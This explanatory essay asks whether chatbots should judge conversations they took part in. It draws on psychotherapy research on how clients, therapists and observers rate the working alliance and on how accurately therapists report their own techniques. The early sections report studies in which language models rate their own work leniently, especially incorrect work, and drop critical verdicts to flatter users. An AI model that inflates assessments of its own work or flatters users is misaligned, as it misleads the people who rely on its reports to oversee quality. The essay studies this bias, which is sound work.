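# Should AI systems judge conversations they took part in, and what do outside observers add?

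## What it means for a model to judge its own conversation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can rate text as well as write it, including conversations they took part in. Suppose a support chatbot has helped a customer with a duplicate charge on a phone bill over forty messages. After the customer says thanks, the company's software adds one more message asking the chatbot to rate how well the conversation went from 1 to 10. The chatbot answers 8, and the number goes into a report on service quality.

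That 8 is a participant rating, a judgement of a conversation by one of its speakers. The customer could give another by filling in a survey. An observer rating comes from someone who took no part in the conversation, such as a supervisor or a second language model, and who works from a recording or transcript. Researchers call a language model that scores or compares text an LLM judge. *ChatChecker* (2025), a framework for testing dialogue systems, uses one as an outside observer. It gives the judge a finished conversation and a prompt to rate the chatbot's performance from 1 to 5, as strictly as a critical human evaluator would.

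Companies like machine ratings because customers rarely answer surveys. The software company Intercom sells an AI support agent named Fin. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* (CSAT is the usual customer satisfaction survey) reports that Intercom's clients sent surveys after 39% of conversations and 21% of those customers replied, so only 8% of conversations got a score. Intercom replaces the survey with an AI score for every conversation. Across 53 client companies, the AI score was 10% below the survey result when people handled the conversation, and above it when Fin did.

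Intercom's explanation is that customers rate bots harshly. The company also had experienced support staff score 2,000 conversations by hand, and the AI score matched theirs with an F-score of 0.8 (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms). But because that figure covers all 2,000 conversations, it could be high even if the errors on Fin's own conversations were mostly in one direction. It is also unclear from the article whether the scorer and Fin run on the same underlying model.

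### What the model receives

A chat model judging its own conversation has only the text in front of it, whereas a person who rates a conversation an hour later remembers it. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running such models, a program stores the dialogue as a list of messages with roles: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model and "system" for standing instructions. The program then joins the list into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. In many formats, the sequence includes markers that show who spoke. The model continues this sequence, which is its context.

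A model asked to judge its own conversation may not have written the assistant turns. Programs normally resend the whole history with every request, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains to developers who build on its Claude models, and the earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. A developer can put another model's words in those messages and ask Claude to judge them as its own. A developer can also quote words that Claude did write in a user turn.

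In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate a piece of work in the same turn that produced it, in a later turn, or in a fresh context, meaning a new session where the work arrives inside a user turn. They also varied whether the judging model had just produced the work itself (on-policy evaluation) or the work came from elsewhere (off-policy evaluation). The phone-bill chatbot is an on-policy judge with its own words in the assistant turns, and they found that models went easiest on themselves in this arrangement.

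"The same model" can mean several things. If the company asks for a judgment in the same session, the model still has everything from the conversation. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which concerns models that check their own code and documents, lists what such a reviewer retains, including the instructions, the intermediate reasoning and the design trade-offs. A new session removes all that but keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, along with any preference for text in its own style (called self-preference in the research literature). Another model of the same family has different weights but probably much the same training, and a model from a different developer shares less.

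How much a new session helps is uncertain. Song tested the idea on 30 pieces of work that contained 150 known errors, and reported that fresh-session reviewers did better than same-session ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed those data without one run of doubtful origin and found low F-scores for both groups, 28.6% and 27.1%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.26). However, these reviewers were looking for mistakes in finished work and did not have to satisfy a customer.

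### Two suspected biases

A chatbot that rates its own conversation may favour itself. This self-serving bias would raise the score whenever the chatbot's conduct is in question. The chatbot may also favour the user, judging in whatever way keeps them content. This relationship-preserving bias is closely related to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) divides sycophancy into flattery of the user's self-image and mirroring of the user's viewpoint.

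In the phone bill example, suppose the chatbot correctly explained that the second charge was a refundable deposit, but the customer did not believe it and left angry. A self-serving judge would score the conversation high, while a relationship-preserving judge would accept the complaint and score it low. If the explanation was wrong and the customer left pleased, both biases would push the score up, and no complaint would alert anyone to the error. The biases may persist even when the company asks for the rating, because the request usually arrives in a user turn and the model may have no sign that it is no longer talking to the customer.

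There is evidence that models both stick to their earlier answers and overreact to contradiction, some of it from a single experiment. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then let them answer again. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer. The same model gave too much weight to opposing advice, which moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as probability theory warrants when the first answer was hidden, and twice as far when it was visible. Supporting advice moved its confidence by nearly the right amount. The advice was presented as coming from another language model, so the overreaction can be explained without assuming that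 the model was flattering the user.

However, the presence of a user does affect a model's judgments. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) used exam-style questions on which two models disagreed. A model endorsed the other model's answer more often when a user proposed it in a follow-up than when the model compared the two answers side by side. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. Each model judged each post twice, once as a story about a narrator and once as the user's own message. Depending on the model, between 27.7% and 46.3% of the critical verdicts on the narrator disappeared when the model addressed the user. For most models, the effect grew when the context described the user's emotional state, especially loneliness or distress.

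None of these experiments had a model grade a whole conversation it took part in. They make both biases plausible but don't show which has the larger effect when they conflict.

### The working alliance and its inventory

Psychotherapy researchers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Both speakers in a therapy session can rate it, and an outsider can rate it from a tape. They very often rate the working alliance, the collaboration between client and therapist. Bordin (1979), in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, gave it three features: agreement on goals, an assignment of tasks, and the development of bonds. For example, a client and therapist might agree that the client should learn to stand up for himself (goal). The therapist asks him to keep a daily record of assertive and submissive acts (task), and he trusts her enough to fill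 it in honestly (bond).

Bordin expected the idea to carry over to teachers and students, and to community groups and their leaders. It loosely fits support chats too, since the customer wants a refund, has to send a copy of the bill, and must trust the chatbot enough to do so. But two speakers can get on well without achieving anything either was there for. Bordin noted in a footnote that prison staff and inmates typically settle on an alliance too, with the shared aim of getting through their time together with as little upset as possible.

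The standard questionnaire is the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), which Horvath and Greenberg published in 1989. It has 36 items, twelve each for goals, tasks and bond, rated from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). According to *The Factor Structure of The Working Alliance Inventory in Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* (Andrusyna, Tang and colleagues, 2001), only clients and therapists filled it in at first, on separate forms, and other researchers later cut it to 12 items and made an observer form, largely by changing the pronouns. On the short form in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, a study of Filipino clients and therapists, clients rate the statement that they and their therapist "collaborate on setting goals for my therapy". The matching observer item is "The client and therapist are working on mutually agreed-upon goals". A language model can also fill in the observer form. *Interactive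 Agents* (2024) had one score counselling transcripts three times and averaged the results.

Changing the pronouns changes the information the rater can use. Raue, Castonguay and Goldfried (1993), in *The Working Alliance*, point out that observers have no direct access to what the speakers think and feel, so they have to infer the bond from tone of voice, empathy, and how comfortably the client explores intimate matters. But observers have no personal stake in the session, and they can work from old recordings.

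Andrusyna and colleagues also found a pattern relevant to chatbots. In observers' ratings of 70 sessions, scores on the goal and task items rose and fell together, along with one item on the client's confidence in the therapist. The remaining bond items formed a separate and largely independent group. A single overall score can therefore combine high ratings for warmth with low ratings for agreement about the work. Two raters can also differ without either being biased. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, treat each participant's rating as one view of a relationship that people experience differently.

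### Comparing two raters

Disagreement alone settles little, so how we measure it matters. In an invented example, an observer scores five support conversations from 1 to 10. Two chatbots then rate the same conversations as participants, each with the transcripts in its own assistant turns. The lenient chatbot rates every conversation two points higher than the observer did. The selective chatbot matches the observer on three conversations and rates the two worst five points higher.

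| Conversation | Observer | Lenient chatbot | Selective chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The simplest comparison is between average scores, and both chatbots' averages are two points higher than the observer's. Cohen's d standardizes this gap by dividing it by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores, pooled over the two raters. For the lenient chatbot, d is 2 / 2.39, or 0.84. For the selective one, it is 2 / 1.92, or 1.04, which is higher only because that chatbot's scores vary less. Both are large effects by convention, so on this measure the two chatbots have much the same fault.

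Correlation with the observer's scores distinguishes the lenient chatbot from the selective one. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, even if one set is higher overall. The lenient chatbot's scores have an r of exactly 1 with the observer's, so the two sets have the same order. The selective chatbot's scores have an r of −0.02, which means almost no linear relation.

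The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between conversations rather than differences between raters. In its stricter version, which requires the raters to give the same numbers and not just the same order, the lenient chatbot drops to 0.74 and the selective one stays near zero. Outside observers are an imperfect standard too. Researchers use the same statistic to check them against each other, and Raue and colleagues' three trained raters reached 0.78 on the whole alliance scale. Andrusyna and colleagues used an ordinary correlation for their two raters and got 0.67, with one item as low as 0.14.

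AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits cases where each conversation either passed or failed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If conversations 1 and 2 are the failures, there are six pairs of one pass and one failure. The lenient chatbot ranks all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1. The selective chatbot ranks one correctly and ties another, for an AUROC of 0.25, which is worse than chance.

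All of this assumes that the observer is right. One way to avoid that assumption is to check whose ratings predict a later outcome, such as whether the customer writes again within a week about the same charge. Therapy researchers do this with symptoms. Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies and found a correlation of .278 between alliance and treatment outcome in face-to-face therapy, equivalent to a d of .579. This correlation is dependable but modest, since squaring it shows that alliance scores account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The timing of the rating also matters, because a client who already feels better may rate the relationship more favorably. For this reason, Andrusyna and colleagues had their observers rate the second session, before treatment had much time to work.

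The selective chatbot's error is worse, because such ratings are usually used to find the conversations that went wrong. Suppose a supervisor has time to read two transcripts and picks the two with the lowest scores. If she uses the lenient chatbot's ratings, she reads conversations 1 and 2 and finds both failures. If she uses the selective chatbot's ratings, she reads 3 and 4, which were adequate, and misses both failures. The selective chatbot's scores are also harder to correct. A few observer ratings are enough to reveal the lenient chatbot's constant two-point bonus, which she can then subtract, but no calculation on the selective chatbot's scores can distinguish conversation 2 from conversation 5, because both have an 8.

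If a model inflates all its ratings of itself by the same amount, it does harm when the absolute scores matter, as when a company compares a chatbot's ratings of itself with customers' ratings of its staff. The failures would still rank lowest. But in Khullar and colleagues' experiments with code, ratings were inflated more for incorrect work than for correct work, which suggests that real models' leniency is uneven.

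## How clients, therapists and observers rate the same therapeutic relationship

Psychotherapy researchers have collected thousands of cases in which a client and therapist rated their relationship on matching forms. Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel (2007), in *A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance*, pooled 53 studies published between 1985 and 2006. Clients rated the alliance higher than their therapists did (d = .63, 44 data sets). If both groups' scores followed bell curves with the same spread, the average client's score would exceed about 74% of the therapists' scores. Clients and therapists agreed only moderately on whether theirs was one of the stronger alliances (correlation of .36, 32 data sets). Both the d and the correlation include an upward correction for the imprecision of the questionnaires.

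Tryon and colleagues point out that clients and therapists, whose ratings correlate at .36, agree about as well as parents and teachers who describe the same child (.35 for children and .37 for adolescents), although .36 may look low for two people who sat in the same room.

Building a good alliance is part of a therapist's job, so if therapists judged their work the way a self-serving chatbot would, they should have given higher scores than their clients. They gave lower ones, which doesn't fit simple self-flattery. Self-flattery is still possible, because the scores are compared only with each other, and both groups could be too generous, clients more so. The alliance also belongs to both people, so a client who scores it high is partly praising her own effort. A therapist's report of the techniques she used would test self-flattery more directly.

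The gap between the two sets of scores varied widely with the setting, from 1.75 in a study of cocaine dependence to −.30 in one of bipolar disorder, where the patients gave the lower scores. The correlations hardly varied once Tryon and colleagues had allowed for chance and measurement error, so agreement about the order of the scores was much the same across settings.

### Why clients give higher scores

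Therapists have more therapeutic relationships to compare than clients do. A therapist with ten years of practice can compare today's client with hundreds of others, while many clients have never been in therapy. Tryon and colleagues suggest that clients may instead compare the therapist with their physicians. Physicians have traditionally decided what is best for a fairly passive patient, so a therapist who asks what the client wants to work on would look unusually collaborative.

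The gap between client and therapist ratings is about the same for trainees (.63) as for experienced therapists (.62). If a long caseload lowered therapists' scores, the trainees' gap should be smaller. Without the substance abuse studies, the gap for experienced therapists drops to .23, so the trainees' gap is much larger, the opposite of the prediction. But the trainees saw mostly mildly disturbed clients, a group with large gaps in general, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

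If the client's inexperience raises the scores, the gap should shrink as the client gets used to therapy. The gap was .78 in treatments of up to 20 sessions and .20 in those of 40 or more. However, all seven data sets in the longest group came from severely disturbed clients, for whom the gap is small anyway, so these figures can't show whether time or illness made the difference. Familiarity may narrow the gap, but it does not seem to close it. In *A meta-analysis of client–therapist perspectives on the therapeutic alliance* (2025), which compared eating disorders with anxiety disorders, clients gave higher ratings than therapists at every stage of treatment.

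Clients who pay nothing may also score the therapist generously out of gratitude, or for fear of giving offence. Tryon and colleagues found the biggest gaps where treatment is usually free or cheap: .96 for clients with substance abuse problems and .79 for mildly disturbed clients, many of them volunteers or students at university counselling centres. The gap for other moderately disturbed clients was .22. But most of the studies did not record fees, and severely disturbed clients fit this explanation less well. Many were in hospital, case management or community programmes, where they presumably paid little too, yet their gap was only .24.

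Ormhaug, Shirk and Wentzel-Larsen (2015), in *Therapist and client perspectives on the alliance*, came closer to testing whether clients give high ratings for fear of offending their therapists. They studied 156 traumatized adolescents at eight Norwegian clinics. Psychologists from the research team collected the ratings after the sixth session and told the adolescents that their therapists would not see them. The adolescents still rated the alliance higher than their therapists did (d = .37). This gap is close to the average of .35 for young clients that Roest, Welmers-van de Poll and colleagues (2023) reported in *A meta-analysis on differences and associations between alliance ratings*, which pooled 78 studies (the gap for parents was .72). The promise of secrecy therefore does not appear to have reduced the gap, and fear of the therapist's reaction probably explains little of it. Gratitude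 could still raise clients' ratings even when they know their therapists won't see them.

Igra, Lavidor and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-analysis of client-therapist perspectives on the therapeutic alliance*, also report the suggestion that therapists rate the alliance low because it is "better safe than sorry". Overlooking a failing alliance may lose them the client, while needless worry does little harm. But a cautious therapist would give low scores to all clients. In the study by Ormhaug and colleagues, therapists filled in a form that asked how the adolescent experienced the relationship, and they tended to underestimate high scores and overestimate low ones. Any imperfect guess produces this pattern, but it means that the therapists were too optimistic about the adolescents who gave low scores, where caution would have helped.

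When a therapist's score was high relative to the adolescent's, the adolescent tended to have more symptoms after treatment. This is partly because a low score from the adolescent widens the difference and also predicts more symptoms by itself.

Clients and therapists may be rating different things. In the Norwegian data, therapists' answers fell into two groups that matched Bordin's theory, one on the bond and one on the tasks. The adolescents' answers grouped by whether a statement was positive or negative, regardless of its topic. Ormhaug and colleagues conclude that young clients report a general feeling about the therapist, while therapists distinguish the bond from the tasks.

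The size of the gap also depends partly on the questionnaire. Igra and colleagues pooled 22 studies of clients with schizophrenia, personality disorders or substance misuse and found an overall gap of .46. The gap was .37 on the Working Alliance Inventory, .03 on a scale developed from interviews with clients and clinicians in community care, and .81 on a mixture of other questionnaires. The client's diagnosis made no clear difference. Only two studies used the community care scale, though, and the ranking of the other questionnaires is unsettled. The Helping Alliance Questionnaire had the smallest gap in Tryon and colleagues' analysis (.17) but belongs to the group with the largest gap in Igra and colleagues' analysis.

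The most plausible general explanation is still that clients and therapists use different standards, but mostly because there is no better explanation. Tryon and colleagues found no study that had asked them about the reasoning behind their ratings.

### The rater's habits

Suppose one therapist rates her relationship with nearly every client 50 out of 60, while a colleague's ratings are nearly all 40. The first therapist may form better relationships, or she may just score more generously. If her clients also give higher ratings than her colleague's clients do, she probably does form better relationships.

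van Benthem, Spijkerman and colleagues (2025), in *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, used this logic on 203 Dutch clients aged 13 to 23 and their 61 therapists. Both sides filled in the 12-item Working Alliance Inventory straight after the first session. The researchers then divided the variation in the scores among three sources. A rater effect is a person's tendency to score everyone high or low. A partner effect is a person's tendency to receive high or low scores from everyone. What remains is the relationship effect, which is particular to one pair.

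Therapists' general tendency to score high or low, regardless of the client, accounted for 44% of the variation in their ratings (the rater effect). Which therapist a client had accounted for 0.8% of the variation in clients' ratings (the partner effect). This is indistinguishable from zero, so clients of the same therapist agreed no more than clients of different therapists. Therapists' tendency to give high scores was uncorrelated with their tendency to receive them (r = −.01).

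That last figure calls for caution because, if clients hardly distinguish between therapists, the therapists' own level of scoring has almost nothing to correlate with, and a result near zero is to be expected. The caseloads were also small, averaging 3.3 clients, and 14 therapists had only one client in the study. The 44% is better supported, as van Benthem and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same design in which the therapist's level accounted for 30% to 45% of the variation in therapists' ratings.

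The same method can test whether both members of a pair saw their alliance as unusually strong. Here the correlation was .14, just short of significance (p = .06). An earlier study of similar size did find that unusually strong alliances were mutual, but its ratings came later in treatment. One session may be too early for two people to form a shared view.

Therapists may compare each client with the others they have seen, but the 44% suggests that they use different baselines. If they all graded strictly by comparison, each would give her average client about the same rating, and therapists' averages would differ far less than they do.

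A therapist's skill can still matter over a whole treatment, although the clients' scores in the Dutch study showed no sign of it after one session. Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, analysed 152 studies and used the number of patients per therapist as an index of how much the therapist contributes. The link between alliance and outcome varied with that number, even after controlling for who rated each.

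### Whose ratings predict the outcome

Observers' ratings are not generally better than clients' or therapists' ratings at predicting the outcome of treatment. The overall correlation of .278 found by Flückiger and colleagues combines every kind of rater, but they also calculated a correlation for each kind. The table compares their results with those of *Alliance in Individual Psychotherapy* (Horvath, Del Re and colleagues, 2011), an earlier analysis of 190 data sets. The number of studies or data sets behind each figure is in brackets.

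| Who rated the alliance | Horvath and colleagues (2011) | Flückiger and colleagues (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Client | .28 (112) | .25 (223) |
| Observer | .29 (40) | .22 (66) |
| Therapist | .20 (23) | .22 (40) |
| Others, such as partners and family members | no separate figure | .25 (48) |

The 2018 figures are all below .278 because they come from a stricter model, which allows for studies that measured the outcome in several ways. They are also very close together, since correlations of .25 and .22 correspond to about 6% and 5% of the variation in outcomes. The differences among the four kinds of rater could be due to chance (p = .078), and the slight trend favours clients over observers.

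In 2011 observers had the highest figure and therapists the lowest, again without a significant difference. Therapists also tended to have the lowest figure in the 1991 and 2002 meta-analyses, but by 2018 theirs equaled that of observers. By then the number of studies with therapist ratings had nearly doubled, and Flückiger and colleagues had separated true observers from family members and other raters, whom the earlier analyses counted together. Because the ranking changes with the sample and the categories, it is not a safe basis for preferring one kind of rater.

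In the earlier analysis, Horvath and colleagues found that the correlation between observers' ratings and treatment outcomes was nearly uniform across studies. Only 4% of the variation between studies was due to something other than chance, compared with 64% for clients and 57% for therapists. Trained observers may apply a scale more consistently than people who fill it in once about their own treatment. But their ratings did not predict outcomes more strongly, perhaps because having to guess what the speakers feel offsets the advantage of distance.

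Most of the studies in these comparisons used only one kind of rater, so the client and observer figures largely come from different patients, treatments and questionnaires. A study in which clients, therapists and observers all rated the same sessions would compare them more fairly.

Equal predictive power does not make the raters interchangeable either. Roest and colleagues found that observers' ratings correlated more strongly with those of young clients (.43) and therapists (.53) than clients' and therapists' ratings did with each other (.32). Observers' slightly closer agreement with therapists might come from a shared professional idea of what an alliance is, and that agreement can't show whose scores are at the right level.

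When raters' scores overlap this little, two raters together can predict outcomes better than either alone. If a client's rating correlates .25 with the outcome, a therapist's correlates .22, and the two ratings correlate .36 with each other, the client's rating alone accounts for 6.3% of the variation in outcomes and both together account for 8.2%. These correlations come from different meta-analyses, so this is only a rough illustration. Van Benthem and colleagues report a similar result from earlier work in the same clinics: young people whose alliance both raters judged strong had eight times the odds of a good outcome, compared with those whose alliance both judged weak.

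### When one person rates both the alliance and the outcome

Clients often rate both the alliance and the outcome, which complicates any claim that their alliance ratings predict the outcome. A client who is cheerful by temperament may rate his therapist highly in the third week and report few symptoms in the twentieth, whatever the therapy did for him, while a gloomy client may do the reverse. Across many such clients, this confound would make alliance ratings correlate with outcomes even if the alliance had no effect.

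Horvath and colleagues tested for this effect and found that the correlation between alliance and outcome was .29 when the same person rated both and .25 when different people did. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .078), but they noted that it had also appeared in earlier meta-analyses and had come closer to significance each time. If the difference is real, shared outlook accounts for only about .04 of the .29 correlation.

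Some outcomes need little or no judgement, such as whether a patient dropped out, stayed sober or went back into hospital. Flückiger and colleagues found that alliance had a correlation of .23 with these outcomes, against .25 with outcomes that clients rated themselves. So the link between alliance and outcome does not come only from some clients rating both favourably.

Using a different rater does not always remove the confound, because a clinician who assesses trauma symptoms by interview still depends on what the patient tells her. Ormhaug and colleagues measured both self-reported and clinician-rated symptoms. The adolescents' alliance ratings significantly predicted the symptoms they reported themselves (a standardized coefficient of −.22, where negative means fewer symptoms). The link with clinician-rated symptoms was weaker and not quite significant (−.15, p = .095). The therapists'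 alliance ratings predicted neither, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the adolescents' and therapists' ratings in how strongly they correlated with symptom change.

The adolescents' alliance ratings correlated .56 with their satisfaction with treatment but only .15 with the change they reported in their symptoms. The ratings would therefore look much better if checked against a satisfaction survey than against a measure of recovery.

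Of the components that van Benthem and colleagues separated in the Dutch study, only the client's individual view of the alliance significantly predicted a good outcome four months later. Each extra point was associated with about 10% higher odds. But the outcome was based mainly on the young people's own reports of their difficulties or substance use, so the same person usually provided both measures. The estimated effect of the therapists' general level of scoring was nearly as large, at 9% per point, but too uncertain to count as a finding. The study is therefore weak evidence that clients are the better judges.

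Ratings made after a client has begun to improve raise a similar doubt. In Flückiger and colleagues' analysis, ratings from the last few sessions correlated .30 with the outcome, and ratings from the first five correlated .22. But early improvement doesn't explain the whole correlation. In 66 studies that reported the correlation with and without adjustment for factors such as initial severity and early progress, the adjustment lowered it from .25 to .22, which was not a significant change.

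### What carries over to a language model

A chatbot that rates its own conversation is in the therapist's position, since its own work is under review. But the fact that therapists give lower scores than clients is no reason to expect the same of a chatbot, because the usual explanations depend on things it lacks. It has no career and, unless someone supplies one, no record of its conversations with other users. Training on many written dialogues may give it some general sense of what a good one looks like, but it would still not know how its last hundred conversations went.

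A company could give the chatbot other cases to compare by including earlier conversations and their scores in the rating request. This might make its ratings stricter, or only more consistent. We can't tell which from the therapy research, because it hasn't established that comparing cases affects even therapists' ratings.

It is also unsafe to assume that a model shares a therapist's professional caution. A therapist may rate the relationship low because she has learned to watch for clients who are about to leave. A model's strictness or leniency comes from its training and from how the request is presented. Khullar and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model is lenient when the work appears as its own.

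Clients' tendency to rate generously may not carry over to customers either. In Intercom's figures, customers gave higher scores than the AI scorer only when a human had handled the conversation. People who feel grateful to a therapist, or worry about hurting her, may not feel that way about software.

A rater's habit of scoring high or low is a closer parallel, and it is a more serious problem for a model. In a clinic with dozens of therapists, generous and strict scorers partly cancel out in the average. A company that runs one model in all its conversations is like a clinic with a single therapist. That model's tendency to score high or low affects every number in the quality report, and averaging over more conversations does not remove it. If the company switches to a new model, the reported quality may jump even though the service has stayed the same.

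Companies have an advantage over clinics in interpreting ratings. Each client in the Dutch study had one therapist, so van Benthem and colleagues could not tell whether a high score meant that the client liked this therapist or would have liked any therapist. A company can route the same customers to different models on different occasions, collect ratings from the customer and the model each time, and have several models rate one transcript. With such data it could separate the quality of a conversation, and of the model's work in it, from a customer's or model's tendency to give high scores.

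The problem of using one rater for two measures applies fully to chatbots. If the phone company asks its chatbot to score both its rapport with the customer and whether the billing problem is solved, a lenient chatbot will inflate both scores, and the company may conclude that rapport solves billing problems. The company's own records of repeat complaints would be a better source for the second measure. When the chatbot gives its rating matters for the same reason. If it does so after the customer has said thanks, it has already seen a kind of outcome, and the score may reflect the thanks more than the forty messages before it.

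Disagreement between the two sides might be a useful warning. Clients usually rate the relationship higher than therapists do, so Tryon and colleagues suggest that a lower rating from the client is unusual and that the therapy may not be going well. A company could likewise have a person read every conversation that the chatbot scored much higher than the customer did. But if customers usually rate chatbots harshly, a fixed threshold would flag mostly ordinary conversations, so the company would first have to find out how large the usual gap is.

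## How accurately therapists report their own conduct

A therapist's conduct is easier to check than her or her client's account of how close they felt, which nobody can disprove. Anyone with a recording can hear, for example, whether she asked a mother and son to talk to each other and stepped in when they began to argue. Researchers use such recordings to measure fidelity, the extent to which a therapist used the techniques the treatment prescribes. The work is slow, and *Therapist Delivery of Evidence Based Practice (EBP) Strategies in a System-Driven Implementation*, a study of children's services, notes that it rarely happens outside research trials. Many clinics rely on therapists' own reports instead.

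### How observers score a session

An observer, or coder, listens with a manual that defines each technique. Some items are counts, and others are ratings of the whole session. With the usual instrument for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that strengthens clients' own motivation to change, coders count questions and reflections and rate qualities such as empathy. The instrument also has thresholds for good practice, but *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of motivational interviewing for vets, cautions that these came from expert consensus, not empirical research.

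Coders need a lot of training. The six research assistants in *Clinical supervision approach predicts evidence-based trauma treatment delivery in children's mental health* attended a two-day clinical course, took a ten-hour online course and read the treatment manual. They then practised on recordings until their scores reached an intraclass correlation of .80.

Even well-trained coders agree much more on some items than on others. In *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings*, Beckman, Lindqvist and colleagues (2022) used coders with 120 hours of training. The intraclass correlation between coders was .98 for the number of open questions and .97 for closed ones, but .69 for empathy and .44 for evocation (how well the practitioner draws out the client's own reasons for change). A coder's evocation score is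 therefore much more a matter of opinion than her count of questions, and another coder may well score it differently.

### Self-reports against the tapes

Beckman and colleagues studied 134 employees of Swedish institutions for troubled young people and adults with addictions. They asked the employees to record a conversation at the start, after six months and after a year. The employees rated themselves after each recording. At the start, their ratings of their own empathy did not correlate with the coders' ratings (.00 in one supervision group and −.01 in the other).

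They did no better on open questions, where the correlations were −.06 and .02, although this item requires only counting. The form offered three answers (more open questions than closed, about the same, or fewer), which limits how high a correlation can go but doesn't explain correlations near zero.

*Should We Use Clinician Self-Report to Tailor Implementation Strategies?* (Schriger, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) compared therapists' reports with coders' ratings for 100 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with young people in the Philadelphia area. The 36 therapists had half an hour of training on the report form and a manual with worked examples, and were asked to complete the form within two days of the session. They reported using a median of 7 out of 12 possible techniques per session, while coders heard 3.

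More experienced therapists tended to exaggerate more. Each additional year in practice was associated with 0.12 more reported techniques and 0.05 fewer observed ones. A clinic that used self-reports to find the therapists who best apply the treatment would therefore tend to pick experienced ones, although newer therapists tended to use more of the techniques on tape. The sample is small and the researchers did not correct for testing several predictors, but the difference between the two trends was clear on all three of their measures.

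Forgetting may account for some of the exaggeration. The trial that supplied these data also had other therapists describe their sessions in an interview, with the client's chart available, and a third group act out what they had done in a role-play. *A Randomized Trial to Identify Accurate Measurement Methods for Adherence* (Becker-Haimes, 2022) reports that the interviews also overestimated how much therapists used the techniques, while the role-plays gave scores comparable to those from the recordings. Therapists apparently showed what they had done more accurately than they described it.

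### Family therapy with and without the family

Family therapists treat a teenager's problems as part of the relationships at home, but they often see the teenager alone. *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy* (Marino, Porter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether therapists' accuracy in reporting their own work depends on whether they see one person or several family members together. The study analysed 165 recordings that 18 therapists at a New York clinic made between 2007 and 2012. The therapist saw one person in 98 of the sessions and several family members in the other 67.

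Right after each session, the therapist rated on a five-point scale how extensively she had used seven techniques. Two coders later rated the recording on the same items. The coders had no previous experience of this work and trained for two months. Their total scores agreed well with each other (.88).

The therapists' totals also agreed fairly well with the coders' (.76), much better than in the Swedish study. But in individual sessions, though not in joint ones, the therapists reported significantly more technique use than the coders heard. The table gives the average scores.

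| Technique | Individual: coders | Individual: therapists | Joint: coders | Joint: therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental monitoring and family rules | 2.06 | 2.18 | 2.75 | 3.04 |
| Preparing someone for a family session | 1.19 | 1.99 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| Coaching family members as they interact | n/a | n/a | 2.53 | 2.06 |
| Family communication and attachment | 2.90 | 2.19 | 3.71 | 3.25 |
| Explaining normal adolescent development | 1.39 | 2.27 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
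| Helping a family member who attends to change | 1.50 | 1.22 | 2.15 | 1.93 |
| Core relational themes, such as trust or fairness | 1.54 | 2.39 | 1.96 | 3.06 |
| All techniques | 1.77 | 2.05 | 2.27 | 2.45 |

Across all sessions, the therapists overestimated how much they used three techniques: preparation for family sessions, adolescent development and core relational themes. They underestimated both their work on communication and attachment and their work with the family members who attended. Vanity would not explain the underestimates, especially since coders heard communication and attachment more than any other technique. Marino and colleagues suggest that therapists saw it as the background to everything they did and so did not count it as a separate technique.

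The contrast between the two formats is weaker than the significance tests suggest. The therapists' total was .28 too high in individual sessions and .18 too high in joint ones, and there were fewer joint sessions, so a gap of the same size would be harder to detect there. The researchers don't report testing whether the two gaps differ. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in a total. If we ignore direction, the therapists' average was off by about .61 per technique in individual sessions and .48 in joint ones, so they were closer in joint sessions but still not very accurate.

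### Why other people in the room might matter

Marino and colleagues had predicted the opposite, thinking that the presence of relatives might lead a therapist to overestimate how much family therapy she was doing. They attribute their result to family techniques being easier to notice when the family is there. If a therapist has a father and daughter practise a difficult conversation, both she and the coder know it happened. If she sees the daughter alone and asks how her father might react, she may think of this as preparation for a family session, while the coder hears an ordinary question.

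The figures for preparation fit this account. Therapists and coders barely agreed about preparation in individual sessions (an intraclass correlation of .10) but agreed well in joint ones (.66). The form told therapists to report what they did, not what they intended, but they may have found the two hard to separate. If this explanation is right, though, some of the "overestimate" is real work that the coders failed to recognize, and a recording alone can't show how much.

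Core relational themes were an exception, because the family's presence did not make therapists' reports of them more accurate. Therapists overestimated these themes by .85 in individual sessions and by 1.10 in joint ones.

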